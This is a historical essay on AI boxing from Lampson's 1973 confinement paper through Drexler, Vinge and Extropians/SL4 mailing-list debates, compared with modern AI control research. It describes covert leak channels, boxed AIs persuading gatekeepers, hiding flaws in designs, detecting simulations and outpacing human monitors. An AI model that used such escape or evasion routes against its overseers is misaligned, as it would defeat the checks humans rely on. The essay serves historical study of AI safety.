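# AI boxing before 2010 and AI control research today

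## What boxing and AI control each try to do

An AI box is an arrangement that cuts an AI system off from the world except for a few watched channels. Writers usually picture a computer with no network connection and a single screen, on which a person reads what the system writes. Some call this "containment" or "confinement". Proponents hoped to get useful work out of a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, without having to trust it. Futurists argued over the idea from the 1980s to the 2000s, often on two e-mail lists. Most of the influential participants came to agree with the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that no box would hold such a machine for long.

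AI control is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, even if they are misaligned and try to cause it. A misaligned system has goals or habits that its developers did not intend and would not accept. The field took shape under that name in 2023 and deals with language models, which power today's chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers in both boxing and AI control avoid relying on the system being aligned. The surviving documents only partly show whether control researchers drew on the older boxing proposals or developed the same ideas independently.

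### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer security researchers studied confinement well before the mailing lists discussed AI boxing, and their concern was ordinary programs such as tax calculators. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973), a researcher at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, imagined a customer who wants to run someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. Operating system designers already knew how to stop a program from opening files it wasn't authorized to read. But the service has to read the data the customer gives it, and it may pass that data to its owner. If the service does its job badly, the customer can use the wrong outputs to claim restitution, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

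Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious. The service can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write it to a file in the owner's directory, or send a message to another program. Others use things that nobody designed for communication. For example, the owner must see the bill, so the service can encode a few bits in the amount it charges.

File locks can leak much more information. If the operating system refuses to open a file that another program already has open, the service can signal a one by opening a file and a zero by closing it, and an accomplice program can read the signal by trying to open the same file. Two more files, used the same way, serve as clocks that show each program when the other has finished, so the pair can pass bits indefinitely. Even without files, the service can compute harder at some times than others, and a program that shares the machine can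 read the message from the changes in speed. That channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but standard coding techniques make it reliable as long as the service has any effect on the machine. Lampson called channels of this sort "covert".

Forbidding a program to call any other program would guarantee its confinement. Lampson thought this rule quite impractical, since even reading from a disk or taking a turn on the processor involves the operating system, and each such request can carry a signal. His own scheme lets the program call other programs if they are trusted or also confined, but the program may keep no memory from one run to the next. The customer decides in advance what the program may put into the remaining channels, including the bill and the load on the machine. The operating system enforces this decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or making pointless disk requests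 to hide the real ones.

Enforcement of this kind can take a lot of resources, so Lampson also described a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage: limiting the number of bits that the covert channels can carry. He acknowledged that someone has to list the channels before anyone can block them, and he doubted that a rigorous method would ever find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

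### When the program is the adversary

The adversary in Lampson's paper is the service's owner, who wants the customer's data and has the service leak it. The safeguards protect the customer, who can safely read the output. A boxed superintelligence may have aims of its own, so it could be the adversary even if no one outside wanted the data. In that case, it would try to use the person who reads its output.

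This breaks the rule that Lampson's scheme depends on. A customer can work out the bill in advance from the vendor's published prices, but nobody can work out a superintelligence's answer in advance, since a person who knew the answer would have no reason to run the machine. The output channel has to stay open, and the system chooses what goes through it. Wrong output may also go unnoticed. A tax office will eventually send back a bad return, but a machine that understands a subject better than its reviewers do could put a deliberate flaw in a drug or computer chip design that still passes every test they know how to run.

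The reference entry on boxing at the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, distinguishes between preventing the system from acting on the world and preventing it from convincing people to let it out. Preventing action is Lampson's problem with a far more capable program. His paper doesn't cover persuasion. The risk of persuasion is why the early debate paid so much attention to the gatekeeper, the person who talks to a boxed AI and can release it. According to the entry, a box is unlikely to hold in the long term, mainly because a superintelligence could persuade someone to release it, but a box might add some safety while developers are still building a machine with good goals.

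The early proposals fall into three families, which people often combined. The first ran the system in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment where a program cannot reach other systems. A more ambitious version placed it in a whole simulated world, which it might take for the real one while its makers watched how it behaved. The second had people review what the AI said or proposed to do before it could take effect. The third limited how much the AI could communicate. A machine that can answer only "yes" or "no" has little room for persuasion, much as Lampson's limit on bits leaves little room for a leak.

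Narrow channels suit an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. "Oracle" describes what a system does, whereas "box" describes what it can reach. Engineers could therefore box a system built to act in the world, or connect an oracle to the open internet, where its answers would reach millions of people with no gatekeeper in between.

### Control, alignment and an untrusted bookkeeper

Alignment is the effort to give AI systems the goals and habits their developers intend. Its nearest equivalent in the older debate was Friendly AI, a name the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used from 2001 for an AI built to have goals that are good for people. Control researchers do not try to change the system's goals. They assume that alignment may have failed unnoticed, and ask how much damage the system could then do despite the safeguards around it.

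A company that does not trust its bookkeeper faces the same choices. Boxing is like locking the bookkeeper in a room without a telephone and having a clerk pass papers through a slot. The company is still exposed to whatever the bookkeeper passes back, and the bookkeeper might talk the clerk into unlocking the door. Control is like giving the bookkeeper a desk and a few keys, having a trusted colleague check the ledgers, and requiring a second signature on large payments. Before relying on these checks, the company might pay someone to attempt a theft under the same rules, to see whether anyone notices. Alignment would mean making the bookkeeper honest, which would make the locks and audits much less important.

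The comparison with a bookkeeper makes boxing look better than it is, because an auditor can follow a bookkeeper's ledgers. Participants in the early debate mostly had in mind a machine whose reasoning no human could follow, whereas control researchers work on systems whose output people or weaker AI systems can still check, at least in part. This difference explains much of the disagreement between the two periods. A box also limits the work that can be done inside it. A bookkeeper locked in a room can add up columns but cannot telephone a supplier about a missing invoice, and the more of the job that lies outside the room, the stronger the pressure to open the door.

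### The Extropians list and SL4

The older of the two e-mail lists belonged to the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation that promoted the use of technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. Its president, Max More, was also the list's most prominent spokesman. In *Extropy Institute information*, More (1997) dated its founding to 1991. In *The Extropian Principles*, a statement of attitudes that Extropians shared "to various degrees", More (1996) wrote that profound innovation "excites rather than frightens us". He wanted powerful technologies to be developed carefully but opposed stifling their development. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, introduced the Extropians as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". So the Extropians who later argued about how to confine an AI generally did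 not oppose building one.

*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable copy of the archive, reproduces a list of notable members that includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, as well as Yudkowsky. Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, all known for early work on digital money, are also on it. The original archive holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day. The searchable copy also covers the successor list, for a total of 256,000 messages over 20 years. The number of people who read the messages without posting is unknown.

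Traffic on the Extropians list varied widely. Timothy May, a founder of the Cypherpunks list on cryptography and privacy, had been one of the most active Extropians. May (1996) recalled in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* that the Extropians wrote more each day than the Cypherpunks for most of 1993. After complaints about noise, the managers tried ratings for posts and quotas for posters, which May thought were worse than the problem. He had left by early 1994. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded the list's statistics for late May and early June of that year to the Cypherpunks. They show 24 messages from 21 people. By January 1996, May was hearing that the list got less than one message a day. Most of the surviving discussion comes from the list's later revival.

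The list also became more public over time. In June 1999 a subscriber named Harvey Newstrom recalled that only paying members could once join and that nobody was allowed to copy a posting to an outsider. He believed that the earliest messages had never been archived. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, replied in mock fury, comparing the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), under the same subject line, reassured him that he had practically everything since 1991 or 1992. That copy was private, however, and the public archive starts only in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server. By spring 1997 anyone could subscribe by e-mail, and the archive was on the web.

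SL4 was an offshoot whose first message dates to 6 February 2000, according to Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky devised for ideas about the future. Yudkowsky (2000) explained in *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale was meant to measure what a person could accept without shock, regardless of what they knew. One early participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky started SL4 for people who could talk coherently about the most shocking possibilities, with human-level general AI as the biggest topic.

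SL4 was stricter than its parent list. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with moderation and a preference for advanced subjects. The two groups remained close. According to a page for SL4's chat room from about 2004, a dozen or more people were usually present, and many of them also frequented the Extropy Institute's room. By October 2011, SL4 was fading but still had a little discussion. *Online Community Aging* (2011) charted its monthly traffic alongside that of three other fading lists.

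These archives are good evidence of the day on which someone made an argument about boxing, the exact words they used, and who answered. They are much weaker evidence of who thought of an argument first, because the first five years of the Extropians list are not publicly accessible. About a year and a half is also missing in the early 2000s, between the end of the old list's archive and the start of its successor's.

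In April 1999 Yudkowsky opened a smaller, private mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the "Singularity", when machines overtake human intelligence and the future stops being predictable. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he required subscribers to get his approval, asked them to treat posts as semi-confidential unless marked public, and invited topics too sensitive to discuss openly. Any plans members had there for containing an AI would not appear in the public archives.

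Readers also cannot infer a community's opinion from its messages. A few persistent posters can make a view look common, and More did not regard the Extropians list as a fair picture of his institute. In *META: New horizons for the Extropians list*, More (1999) proposed shutting the list down for a while because it lacked the quality and civility he wanted. A famous person's membership does not show that he ever read a thread on boxing. Silence is hard to interpret as well, especially on SL4, where the moderator discouraged people from going over the basics again. When an argument for boxing stops appearing there, its supporters may have changed their minds or grown tired of hearing that the matter was settled.

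## Drexler's confinement and Vinge's reply, 1986 to 1993

The British mathematician I. J. Good raised the problem of controlling a superintelligence in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the idea of the Singularity to this paper. An "ultraintelligent machine", Good's name for a superintelligence, could design a better machine than itself, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

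Gizmodo points out that books and essays quoting the passage almost always cut off that proviso, so many readers have never seen it. They also leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claimed that human survival depended on building the machine early. The proviso is circular because the owners would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and they would have to trust its answer before they had any other way to control it. If the machine only seemed docile, following its instructions could free it.

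*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the forum LessWrong, quotes Good from 1959, when he thought the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he was arguing against people who thought it enough to be ready to cut the power. He wrote that a machine whose advice people followed could recommend its own operators and high pay for them, and could select older men who had no fear of losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch a machine's "motivation" as they watch a politician's. The timeline also quotes a writer named Cade, who in 1966 imagined a machine that advises a government. The government could restrict the machine's data and get worse advice, or restrict nothing and in effect hand the country over to the machine.

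### Drexler on trustworthy machines

Drexler was more hopeful in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book is mainly about nanotechnology, which he expected to produce "assemblers", molecular machines that build things atom by atom. Some of them, the "replicators", would also copy themselves. He expected AI to do much of the design work and saw the same danger in both technologies, since either could produce hardware that acts quickly and independently.

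Drexler distinguished "technical AI", which deals with the physical world and leads to automated engineering, from "social AI", which deals with human minds and leads to machines that can pass for a person in conversation. Technical AI would have more effect on the pace of technology and might be easier to build, since an engineering system doesn't need to mimic people. In an endnote, he warned that a machine that could pass for human would be able to "plot and scheme", perhaps to persuade people to give it more information and ability. The distinction suggests building artificial engineers that know very little about people, as a precaution. But Drexler conceded in another note that the boundary can easily blur, because anyone who wants a more useful engineering system will try to make it understand human speech and wishes.

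Drexler also estimated how fast such machines would think. Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, and the experimental electronic switches of the day responded a hundred million times faster. Signals travel along nerves at under 100 metres a second and along wires about a million times faster. Using the lower ratio, Drexler expected brain-like hardware to run about a million times as fast as a brain. He pictured a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that draws fifteen megawatts, heats three tons of cooling water a minute to boiling, and does a year of an engineer's work every ten seconds. This machine is not boxed, since optical fibres carrying as much data as a million television channels connect it to other AI systems and to the assemblers that build its designs for testing.

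For safety, Drexler relied mostly on redundancy. In his example, a suspension bridge needs five cables, each cable breaks about once a year, and a repair takes a day. With only five cables, the first break brings the bridge down. By his figures, the bridge lasts about ten years with six cables and more than ten million years with ten. A reader later found a problem with the arithmetic, but redundancy still works as long as the cables fail independently. A dozen copies of one flawed design would all fail together, so he recommended "design diversity", in which several programmers solve the same problem separately and a computer runs all their programs and takes a vote.

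Drexler inferred from the way institutions restrain one another that "AI systems can control AI systems". Within a single system, some parts would propose ideas and others would criticise them, as scientists do with one another, and the parts that rejected a plan on ethical grounds would serve as a conscience. A machine that thought a million times faster than people would also have more time for second thoughts. Of separate systems, he wrote that "we will use them to check and balance one another", much as a constitution divides power within a government. Only some would have to be trustworthy, provided those could help people plan precautions against the rest.

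Unlike the cables of a bridge, two AI systems with a common aim might fail together on purpose, and a vote between them would then give no warning. The scheme also needs at least one trustworthy system from the start, so its users would still face Good's problem of telling a docile machine from one that only seems docile.

### The sealed laboratory

Drexler designed his most elaborate containment for replicators. His "sealed assembler laboratory" is a thumb-sized device that plugs into a computer. The user builds things on the screen with a joystick while a molecular arm inside the device makes the same moves with real atoms, in a space no wider than a human hair. Sensors surround that space, followed by an incendiary charge, a thick shell of diamond composite and more sensors. If anything breaks through in either direction, the charge burns the contents at a temperature no substance can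 withstand, and the shell contains the blast.

Only information leaves the laboratory. Someone who makes a useful object inside submits the design to a public safety review, and if it passes, assemblers with built-in limits can make the object outside. Drexler valued this "chance to pause between design and release". He also wanted to use the laboratories for contests in which engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would invent dangerous replicators and defences against them. People could then learn what a reliable defence requires before they needed one.

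The plan works because simple replicators have no intelligence. Drexler noted this, and added that nobody would design them to escape, so containing them "seems no great challenge". He had less faith in walls against intelligent opponents, and wrote that no fixed wall would be proof against "large-scale, organized malice". A replicator's design is harmless until somebody builds it, but a boxed superintelligence could use the same channel that carries the design out to influence whoever reads its output.

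### A prisoner a million times faster

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) credited Drexler with the view that people could keep superhuman devices under rules or in physical confinement, then examine and use their results safely. He called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". The only work by Drexler that Vinge cites is *Engines of Creation*, and his summary matches the book only loosely, since its sealed walls surround replicators. For AI, Drexler relied mainly on diverse systems that check one another. Vinge responded to the proposals for confinement and rules but did not address these mutual checks.

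Vinge argued that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house, with limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that, over some years of their own time, the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The slightly changed version in the *Whole Earth Review*, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), replaced "helpful advice" with "a way to escape". This loses the best part of the original idea, which is that prisoners don't have to break out, because their masters free them by following advice that is useful.

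Drexler also used the figure of a million. At that speedup, the prisoner gets ten years of thought in a little over five minutes of outside time, more than 900 years while a guard sleeps for eight hours, and about 19,000 years in a week.

Vinge called this kind of mind "weakly superhuman", because it only thinks faster than a human, and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Elsewhere in the essay he remarked that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, which for this prisoner would pass in about a day. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. By the same reasoning, a fast human prisoner can find only the escapes that a patient human could find, and extra time won't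 help if the jailers have left none of those. Jailers of a strongly superhuman prisoner could not even list the escapes they had to block, but Vinge did not work out the confinement argument for that case.

The prisoner's speed also gives it no extra information, because questions and data still arrive at the pace of the people outside. If a jailer types forty words a minute, the prisoner waits more than two weeks for each word and receives about 210 of them in its ten years of thought. Other futurists commenting on Vinge's ideas in 1998 made the related point that a very fast mind of human quality would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get slower people to cooperate. Drexler had expected fast AI to replace many experiments with calculation, but only because assemblers would build precisely from standard parts, which are much more predictable than people.

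This reply works best if the confined machine starts with little information. A machine worth consulting probably has a great deal already, perhaps including much of what people have written about one another. Cade's dilemma applies here, since withholding information from the machine makes it a worse adviser.

In Vinge's scenario the jailers also leave the machine running, but they could run it for one second, giving it eleven and a half days of thought, and then stop it for eleven and a half days while they read the answer. The machine would then have no more time than they have. They could also wipe its memory after each run, a rule that Lampson had proposed for confined programs, so that it could never spend years on a plan. All this assumes that the jailers stay willing to stop the machine, which Good had doubted in 1970. They would also give up the speed that made the machine worth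 building, because a machine that runs for one second in every eleven and a half days does about as much thinking as one person who never sleeps.

Vinge's thought experiment also assumes that the confined mind wants to get out. Readers who imagine themselves confined to the house would want to leave, but Vinge did not argue that a machine would. One of the 1998 commentators thought that a superintelligence would keep the values its creators gave it, and would not revolt merely because it was clever, unless they had made a serious mistake. But the box is meant to guard against such a mistake.

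### Rules and rivals

Vinge's other argument was about rules built into the machine's mind, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition between people would then favour the more dangerous models. He still found it wonderful to imagine a willing slave with a thousand times your abilities, which could satisfy your every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left free.

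Earlier in the essay, Vinge had argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Drexler had made a similar argument in 1986, writing that a country that stopped its own AI research would at most let another take the lead. But unlike Vinge, he thought the leader could be careful. He wanted the democracies to keep a lead large enough "to proceed with caution", because people who fear they are losing a race might panic. He also hoped to give the followers less reason to catch up. If the leader made cheap, limited assemblers available to everyone, which could build houses and computers but not nuclear weapons or dangerous replicators, most people would have little reason to develop unrestricted ones. Drexler admitted that this would only delay the danger. He also thought that once swift replicators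 or advanced AI existed, falling behind by a single day could be fatal.

Vinge gave no evidence that safety reduces ability, and some rules make a machine more useful to its owner. A rule against deceiving the owner does this, just as brakes make a car more useful to its driver. Competition favours the unrestricted machine when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, or comes too late to affect the sale. Both could easily be true of a superintelligence, so his argument is strongest in the case that worried him. Even there, its strength depends on how much a precaution reduces ability and how close the nearest rival is, and he estimated neither. A developer with a two-year lead can take a precaution that slows its work by a tenth and still stay ahead, but one with a one-week lead probably can't.

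Vinge aimed this argument at rules, but it is a stronger objection to boxes, because a box prevents nearly all of a machine's actions while a rule forbids only particular ones. Jailers could answer the first half of his case, about the fast prisoner, by pausing the machine. But pauses also make the machine slower, and the second half of his case is that people who slow down fall behind their rivals. They would face this pressure even before the public started asking for the release of a useful machine. Together the two halves make a good case that a box would be impractical, though hardly "intrinsically" so, because how far caution sets a developer back depends on what its rivals do. If all of them accepted the same precautions, none would fall behind. Drexler had already considered worldwide agreements to suppress AI and thought them almost impossible to enforce, since AI software is intangible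 and no inspector could be sure that some laboratory, or a hacker in a basement, was not close to a breakthrough.

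## Sealed laboratories and simulated worlds on the Extropians list, 1998 to 2000

In December 1998 Brian Atkins asked the Extropians list whether anyone there had discussed how to contain an AI securely. Many members seemed to think that a superintelligence would break out no matter what its keepers did, which he found "a little far-fetched". Another member, Billy Brown, gave him six reasons to believe that it would. Atkins quoted all six in his reply of 9 December, *Re: Singularity: AI Morality* (Atkins, 1998).

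Brown first argued that nobody had ever securely contained even software written by people, and he could not think of an operating system that had never had a serious security problem. A superintelligence would need much faster machines running much more complex programs, which would be even harder to secure. It would also program better than any human, so its attacks would be harder to spot than a human hacker's.

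The rest of his list concerned people. Somebody has to talk to an AI to find out what it is like, and it could persuade or bribe that person, or give away valuable programs that contained "seeds of itself". It could go to court as a person held in slavery, and if it acted as its own lawyer it would probably win. Reporters would interview it, which would let it campaign for public sympathy. Brown said he had thought of all this in fifteen minutes, and asked what a mind with an IQ of 1,000 would come up with.

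Atkins answered by imagining a large corporation that wants a "slave" superintelligence to bring down its rivals. The corporation cuts the machine off from the internet and every other computer, keeps it in a physically secure room and makes the staff who deal with it follow very strict procedures. Atkins thought this should hold, barring the sort of silly plot device television writers use.

The building deals with more of Brown's list than one might expect. A program can't use a flaw in an operating system to reach other programs and machines, because there are none in the room. The company keeps the project secret, so it won't invite reporters, and no court will hear a case about it. But the company still means to use the machine against its rivals, so somebody has to carry plans or programs out of the room, and any of them could contain the seeds that Brown described. The strict procedures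 that govern how the staff behave don't help them recognise when a good business plan is also an escape plan.

Brown's point about the fifteen minutes is a version of Lampson's doubt that anyone could list every leak in a complex system. It shows that a defender's list will be incomplete, which is a reason for caution, but not that the missing attacks would work. Most of the ways burglars can think of to get into a bank vault fail, for example.

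Another difficulty was that containment depended on every AI researcher, not just those in one laboratory. On 15 December Dan Clemmensen was arguing with a member who posted as Samael, who thought that an AI with a fixed overriding goal would never have a reason to change it. Samael asked why a machine programmed to believe that painting things red is good would want more intelligence. Clemmensen (1998) replied that intelligence helps with almost any goal, so an AI would want more of it as a means. He also expected most AI researchers to be tempted to let their systems reprogram themselves, and containment would fail if even one of them gave in.

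### Bradbury's simulated world

On 23 October 1999, Skye Howard suggested testing new medical devices on a simulated human body before putting them into a real one, although this might take more computing power than a medium-sized country had. Robert Bradbury (1999) applied the idea to AI the next day in *Preventing AI Breakout*. He argued that the danger of a self-modifying AI lay in its connection to the real world. If it lived in a simulation of that world instead, its changes would come more slowly and people could monitor them. If it showed signs of modifying itself to sabotage anything outside the simulation, they could suspend or delete it.

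Bradbury did not know whether anyone could guarantee that the AI would never discover the simulation and escape from it. He also did not know how to make everyone else keep their AIs in simulated worlds, a problem he compared to stopping petty dictators from releasing biological weapons. He hoped that rational people would not risk their own deaths, so his remaining worry was irrational people. Yudkowsky replied that he would build an AI outside a simulation, and he objected to the label.

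Bradbury apologised in case the list had already discussed this, and Yudkowsky told him that it had. So even active members were proposing ideas again without knowing their history. A commenter on *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the LessWrong timeline, found that the archive's settings kept all its messages out of Google, and made a copy that Google could index. Before then, an outsider searching the web for ways to contain an AI would probably not have found these threads.

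Matt Gingell thought Bradbury was worrying too much. He compared the fear of a program that improves itself into a god to the fear that Los Alamos would start a chain reaction and destroy the world. He found the idea frightening and memorable, but thought it made little sense on reflection. He wrote that nobody, "Eliezer excepted", was proposing to connect the AI to a nanotechnology factory. He also saw no need for the simulated world to resemble ours, as long as it was interesting and consistent enough to make the experiment worth doing. For some purposes, he thought, it might not even matter whether the AI found out that its world was simulated.

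The comparison with Los Alamos supports Bradbury as much as Gingell. Physicists there took the possibility of igniting the atmosphere seriously, and they set it aside because they calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it. Nobody on the list had a comparable calculation for a self-improving program.

John Clark argued that competition would undermine the proposal, as Vinge had argued in 1993 about built-in rules. Clark asked the list to imagine two equally clever people, one raising an AI in a simulated world and the other in the real one. He held that an intelligence needs a teacher and that its environment is the best one. Any early simulation would be "a simple cartoon world", so the AI raised there would be duller, and its owner would end up with less money and fewer imitators. Clark also doubted that Bradbury could persuade even the members of the list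 to follow the rule, let alone everyone else.

The proposal still came up after the thread ended. The magazine Reason (2007) discussed "AI babies" that would grow up in virtual worlds, and asked what would keep a superintelligent one from moving onto the web. The transhumanist James Hughes pointed to the Storm worm, malicious software that had by then infected over 50 million computers and attacked those who tried to stop it.

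### Could the AI tell, and could people fool it?

Yudkowsky thought that a mind twice as smart as his own would "almost certainly" discover the simulation, because it would notice that it was running on the rules of a computer and that somebody had designed it. A mind smarter than a human genius could infer from the design that its makers had evolved, then guess their motives, and from those the most likely reason for keeping an AI in a cage. It could then drop mysterious hints until people talked to it, or find a chain of argument that would make them let it out. He wrote, "You really can't outwit something that's smarter than you are", and asked whether a nineteenth-century scientist could have worked out the necessary precautions.

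Anders Sandberg disputed both parts of this on 25 October. Many scientists think a computer could in principle calculate everything that happens in the physical world, and Sandberg asked whether our world would then count as a simulation. He suggested imagining an AI inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. The simplest consistent explanation of that world is the grid and its rules, so the AI has no reason to suppose another world lies outside. He replied to the claim about outwitting: "Ever tried to rear children? Outwitting goes both ways."

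Yudkowsky answered that an explanation that stopped at the grid would be incomplete because it would leave out where the grid came from. He admitted that his argument depended on his belief that some features of our world, including conscious experience, were beyond any computer. He had learned to reason about such matters by trying to explain those features, and if the belief was false, then "all my reasoning is wrong". When Gingell pressed him further, he conceded, in a passage that Gingell quoted back to him, that he did not know whether a genius that had evolved naturally in a Life universe could deduce that it was in a simulation. He still thought it would know that it was not seeing the lowest level of reality.

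The concession matters because Bradbury was thinking of such a mind. A designed AI might recognise a designer's work in itself, as Yudkowsky argued, but Bradbury expected developers to produce AI by scrambling code at random and keeping the best results, much as evolution does. The keepers could still intervene without being detected if their changes were no larger than the random noise in the simulated world. Bradbury asked how we could ever discover that a superintelligent alien had nudged the comet that hit the Earth 65 million years ago, or that somebody had chosen the speed of light. He thought the case for detection assumed an AI that had grown "big" compared with its world, one that had mastered all its physical laws and controlled much of its matter and energy.

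Detection therefore depends on more than intelligence. An AI that has never seen anything outside its world has nothing to compare it with, however clever it is. Parents keep up the story of Father Christmas for years mainly because they know more than their children and decide what the children see. The keepers of a simulated world would have an extreme form of this advantage, which Yudkowsky's remark about outwitting leaves out.

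Children fool their parents too, despite knowing less and having less developed minds, which was probably Sandberg's point. Another member, KPJ, suggested that adults make this easy by treating children as though they could not think. Yudkowsky joked that, judging by the people who had tried to raise him, outwitting went only one way. Sandberg's example refutes the claim that a lesser mind can never outwit a greater one, but it offers an AI's keepers too little reassurance, because a child who wants a biscuit has to fool a parent only once, while the keepers have to fool the AI every day for as long as the simulation runs.

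### Brown's five objections

Brown, who now signed himself as a Microsoft-certified engineer, thought the thread was "wandering off into left field". In a message of 25 October 1999, he set aside the question of a perfect simulation and asked what would happen to people who tried to run a real one and get work out of it. Joseph Sterlynne defended the simulation point by point the next day, and Brown replied on 27 October.

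He first argued that nobody could build a bug-free simulation of anything like the real world until long after AI programmers existed, which would be too late to help with the first of them. The question for him was whether people could get the number of defects low enough to be "even halfway convincing". Sterlynne replied that an AI raised entirely in a defective world might never know what would count as evidence that somebody had built that world.

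Brown conceded that this was possible, but thought it would defeat the purpose. Simulating a world from the fundamental laws of physics takes far too much computing, so its builders have to add many layers of approximation. An AI that took measurements would find that light usually refracted one way but occasionally refracted in others. It might realise why. If it didn't, it would conclude that the laws of nature vary in extremely complex ways, and then it could not solve most of the problems people wanted it to solve.

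This objection does not require a superintelligence. Brown expected the question to become relevant between 2005 and 2020, and he thought that even the best simulations of that period would look obviously artificial to a careful human observer. The objection assumes that the AI studies the physical world, so it doesn't apply to Gingell's experimental playground. Nobody in these exchanges considered the opposite mistake of taking the real world for a simulation, which language models have since made.

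Brown next argued that people have to tell an AI about the real world to get useful work out of it. An AI used for any commercial purpose, he wrote, would know all about its situation "because you'll have to tell it". Sterlynne proposed giving the AI a simulated universe much like ours that contained the problem people wanted solved. The AI could then solve it without hearing of any real person or place, and would have no way of interfering with them. But the simulation would have to be accurate enough for the solution to work in the real world, and Brown had just argued that this was not feasible.

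This difficulty too arises for any useful system, and how serious it is depends on the job. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. But a system that negotiates contracts or diagnoses patients needs to know a great deal about people. Language models have more of this knowledge than Brown could have expected anyone to supply, because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing before giving them any work.

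He also pointed out that using the AI's work means breaching one's own security again and again. People will build what it designs, follow its advice or, "god forbid", run software it writes, and each time it gets another chance to break out. Sterlynne thought the keepers would be almost omniscient and could read the AI's thoughts, steer its projects through characters planted in the simulation, or alter its code directly. He admitted that a very clever AI that grew suspicious might sneak something into a design.

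Brown replied that being able to see everything is very different from understanding it. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that the keepers could easily read the AI's conscious thoughts. If it had an IQ of 100 and ran at human speed, three to five specialists could probably keep up with it. At an IQ of 200 and ten times human speed, it would be hard to find enough people who could follow. At an IQ of 500 and a hundred times human speed, the best specialists would be "scratching their heads".

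Those figures combine two problems that have different remedies. If speed were the only difficulty, the keepers could slow the machine down or hire more people, expanding a team of five to fifty at ten times human speed and to five hundred at a hundred times. Neither step helps if nobody can follow the AI's reasoning. Any system that does useful work will have plenty of chances to escape, because their number depends only on how much people use it. How likely people are to catch an attempt depends above all on how far the AI's abilities exceed theirs.

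Brown's fourth worry was that the longer containment worked, the harder it would be to maintain and the worse the eventual breach would be. In Brown's example, a simulated world holds AI 1.0, which has an IQ of 100 and thinks at human speed. A few years later, data centres run thousands of copies of AI 3.0, which has an IQ of 150 and thinks at 100 times human speed. A few years after that, desktop computers run millions of copies of AI 6.0, which has an IQ of 300 and thinks at 10,000 times human speed.

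Sterlynne did not see why containment should get harder, since an AI might never realise its situation however intelligent it was. Brown answered with a rough rule that the chance of fooling an AI rises in proportion to the effort people put in and falls in proportion to its intelligence. Having more AIs also makes it more likely that one of them will notice. If each of a million copies has a one-in-a-million chance of seeing through its world, and the copies are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent. But copies of one program are hardly independent. In identical circumstances they would all notice or all fail to, so the danger comes mostly from differences in the work people give them.

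Growth in numbers and speed can overwhelm the keepers even if no single copy is a genius. A million copies at 10,000 times human speed would do as much thinking as ten billion people, and no keeper could review that much work by hand. The leap from an IQ of 100 to 300 does assume superintelligence, but Brown's argument doesn't depend on it.

His last objection was that an AI people can contain is, "almost by definition", one that does not need locking up. If AIs turn out to be very smart people, he thought it would be better to give them citizenship and let them work for a living. If they take off into superintelligence and can crack any existing security, a simulated world is only "a fancy sandbox" and will not stop them.

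This argument is the weakest, and it depends on superintelligence more than any of the others. It assumes that anything dangerous is impossible to contain, which is not true even of people. Prisons hold many people who would do serious harm outside and are no cleverer than their guards. An AI with bad goals and ordinary human ability could do a lot of damage if its owners ran thousands of copies, and it might still be possible to contain.

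In February 1999, in an exchange about built-in values, Brown himself had expected that people could devise a scheme for controlling any mind that did not change and wasn't too much smarter than they were. On 27 October he wrote that securing a simulated world against a human attacker or a "low-end AI" might be feasible, but that anything even moderately superhuman would easily escape. The participants said little about how to use an AI in that lower range. Most of them expected AI to pass through it quickly and become much more capable, and Brown was not worried about an AI unless it was far more intelligent than people.

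### A text terminal and a sledgehammer

The subject came up again in December 1999, after a member named Jeff Nordahl asked why anyone wanted to create an AI. Yudkowsky answered on 12 December that the purpose was to bring about something substantially smarter than humans, and so to end human history before nanotechnological war made it "ugly". Ken Clements reported that he and others had found a way around every method they had thought of for preventing a runaway AI.

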